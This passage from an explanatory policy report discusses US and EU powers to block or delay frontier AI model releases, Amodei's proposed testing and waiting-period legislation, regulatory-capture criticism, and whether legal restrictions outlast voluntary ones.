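Anthropic repeated its support for a blocking power in its statement on the Fable 5 order, but objected that Commerce had followed no transparent statutory process. The Center for American Progress also wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. Such a law would have made the Fable 5 order easier to challenge and perhaps harder to justify, but it would also have given future orders a much stronger legal basis.

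In November Amodei outlined legislation that would cover more than model releases. It includes risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, and government power to block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a wait of this kind that lasts 14 days.

The waiting period would be hard to enforce because an inspector would have to know which models a company's researchers were using and for what. This is probably a good reason to combine it with evaluators who work inside the company.

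Critics object that such rules would entrench the largest companies. Testing and audits cost a similar amount however many customers a developer has, and Anthropic can afford them more easily than a new competitor can. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

One reply is that the rules can exempt small companies. Amodei's testing requirement applies only above a compute threshold, and SB 53's main duties apply only above $500 million in revenue. A waiting period would mostly slow the leader, since only a company with a much stronger model would have to wait, giving its rivals time to catch up. The reply is weaker for a start-up that reaches the frontier with a small staff, because it would cross a compute threshold just when a delay would hurt it most.

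The objection is stronger against the current US arrangement. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports critics' warnings that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that companies that officials did not brief could have to decide whether to opt in without seeing the terms. The Cato Institute (2026) objects that the criteria and the trusted partners are secret too. Published tests with a right of appeal would still cost small companies money, but they would make it much harder for officials to favour anyone.

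### Whether legal gates have lasted longer

Government restrictions on specific models have so far been brief. Commerce's order lasted 18 days and the limit on GPT-5.6 about 12, while Anthropic has voluntarily restricted Mythos 5 for almost six months. But the government lifted Commerce's order after getting a new classifier and a set of promises, so the order's short duration does not mean that the government gave in. SB 53 has been in force for 11 months, but it mostly requires disclosures that the leading companies were already making in some form. The EU has had the power to withdraw a model for four months and apparently has not used it.

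It is therefore too early to say whether legal gates are more durable. They might be, mainly because a company cannot repeal them when they become expensive. But governments can also change course quickly, at least when they act without new legislation. In May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded an earlier export rule on AI models, saying the rule "stifled American innovation", and 13 months later it used export law to take two models off the market.
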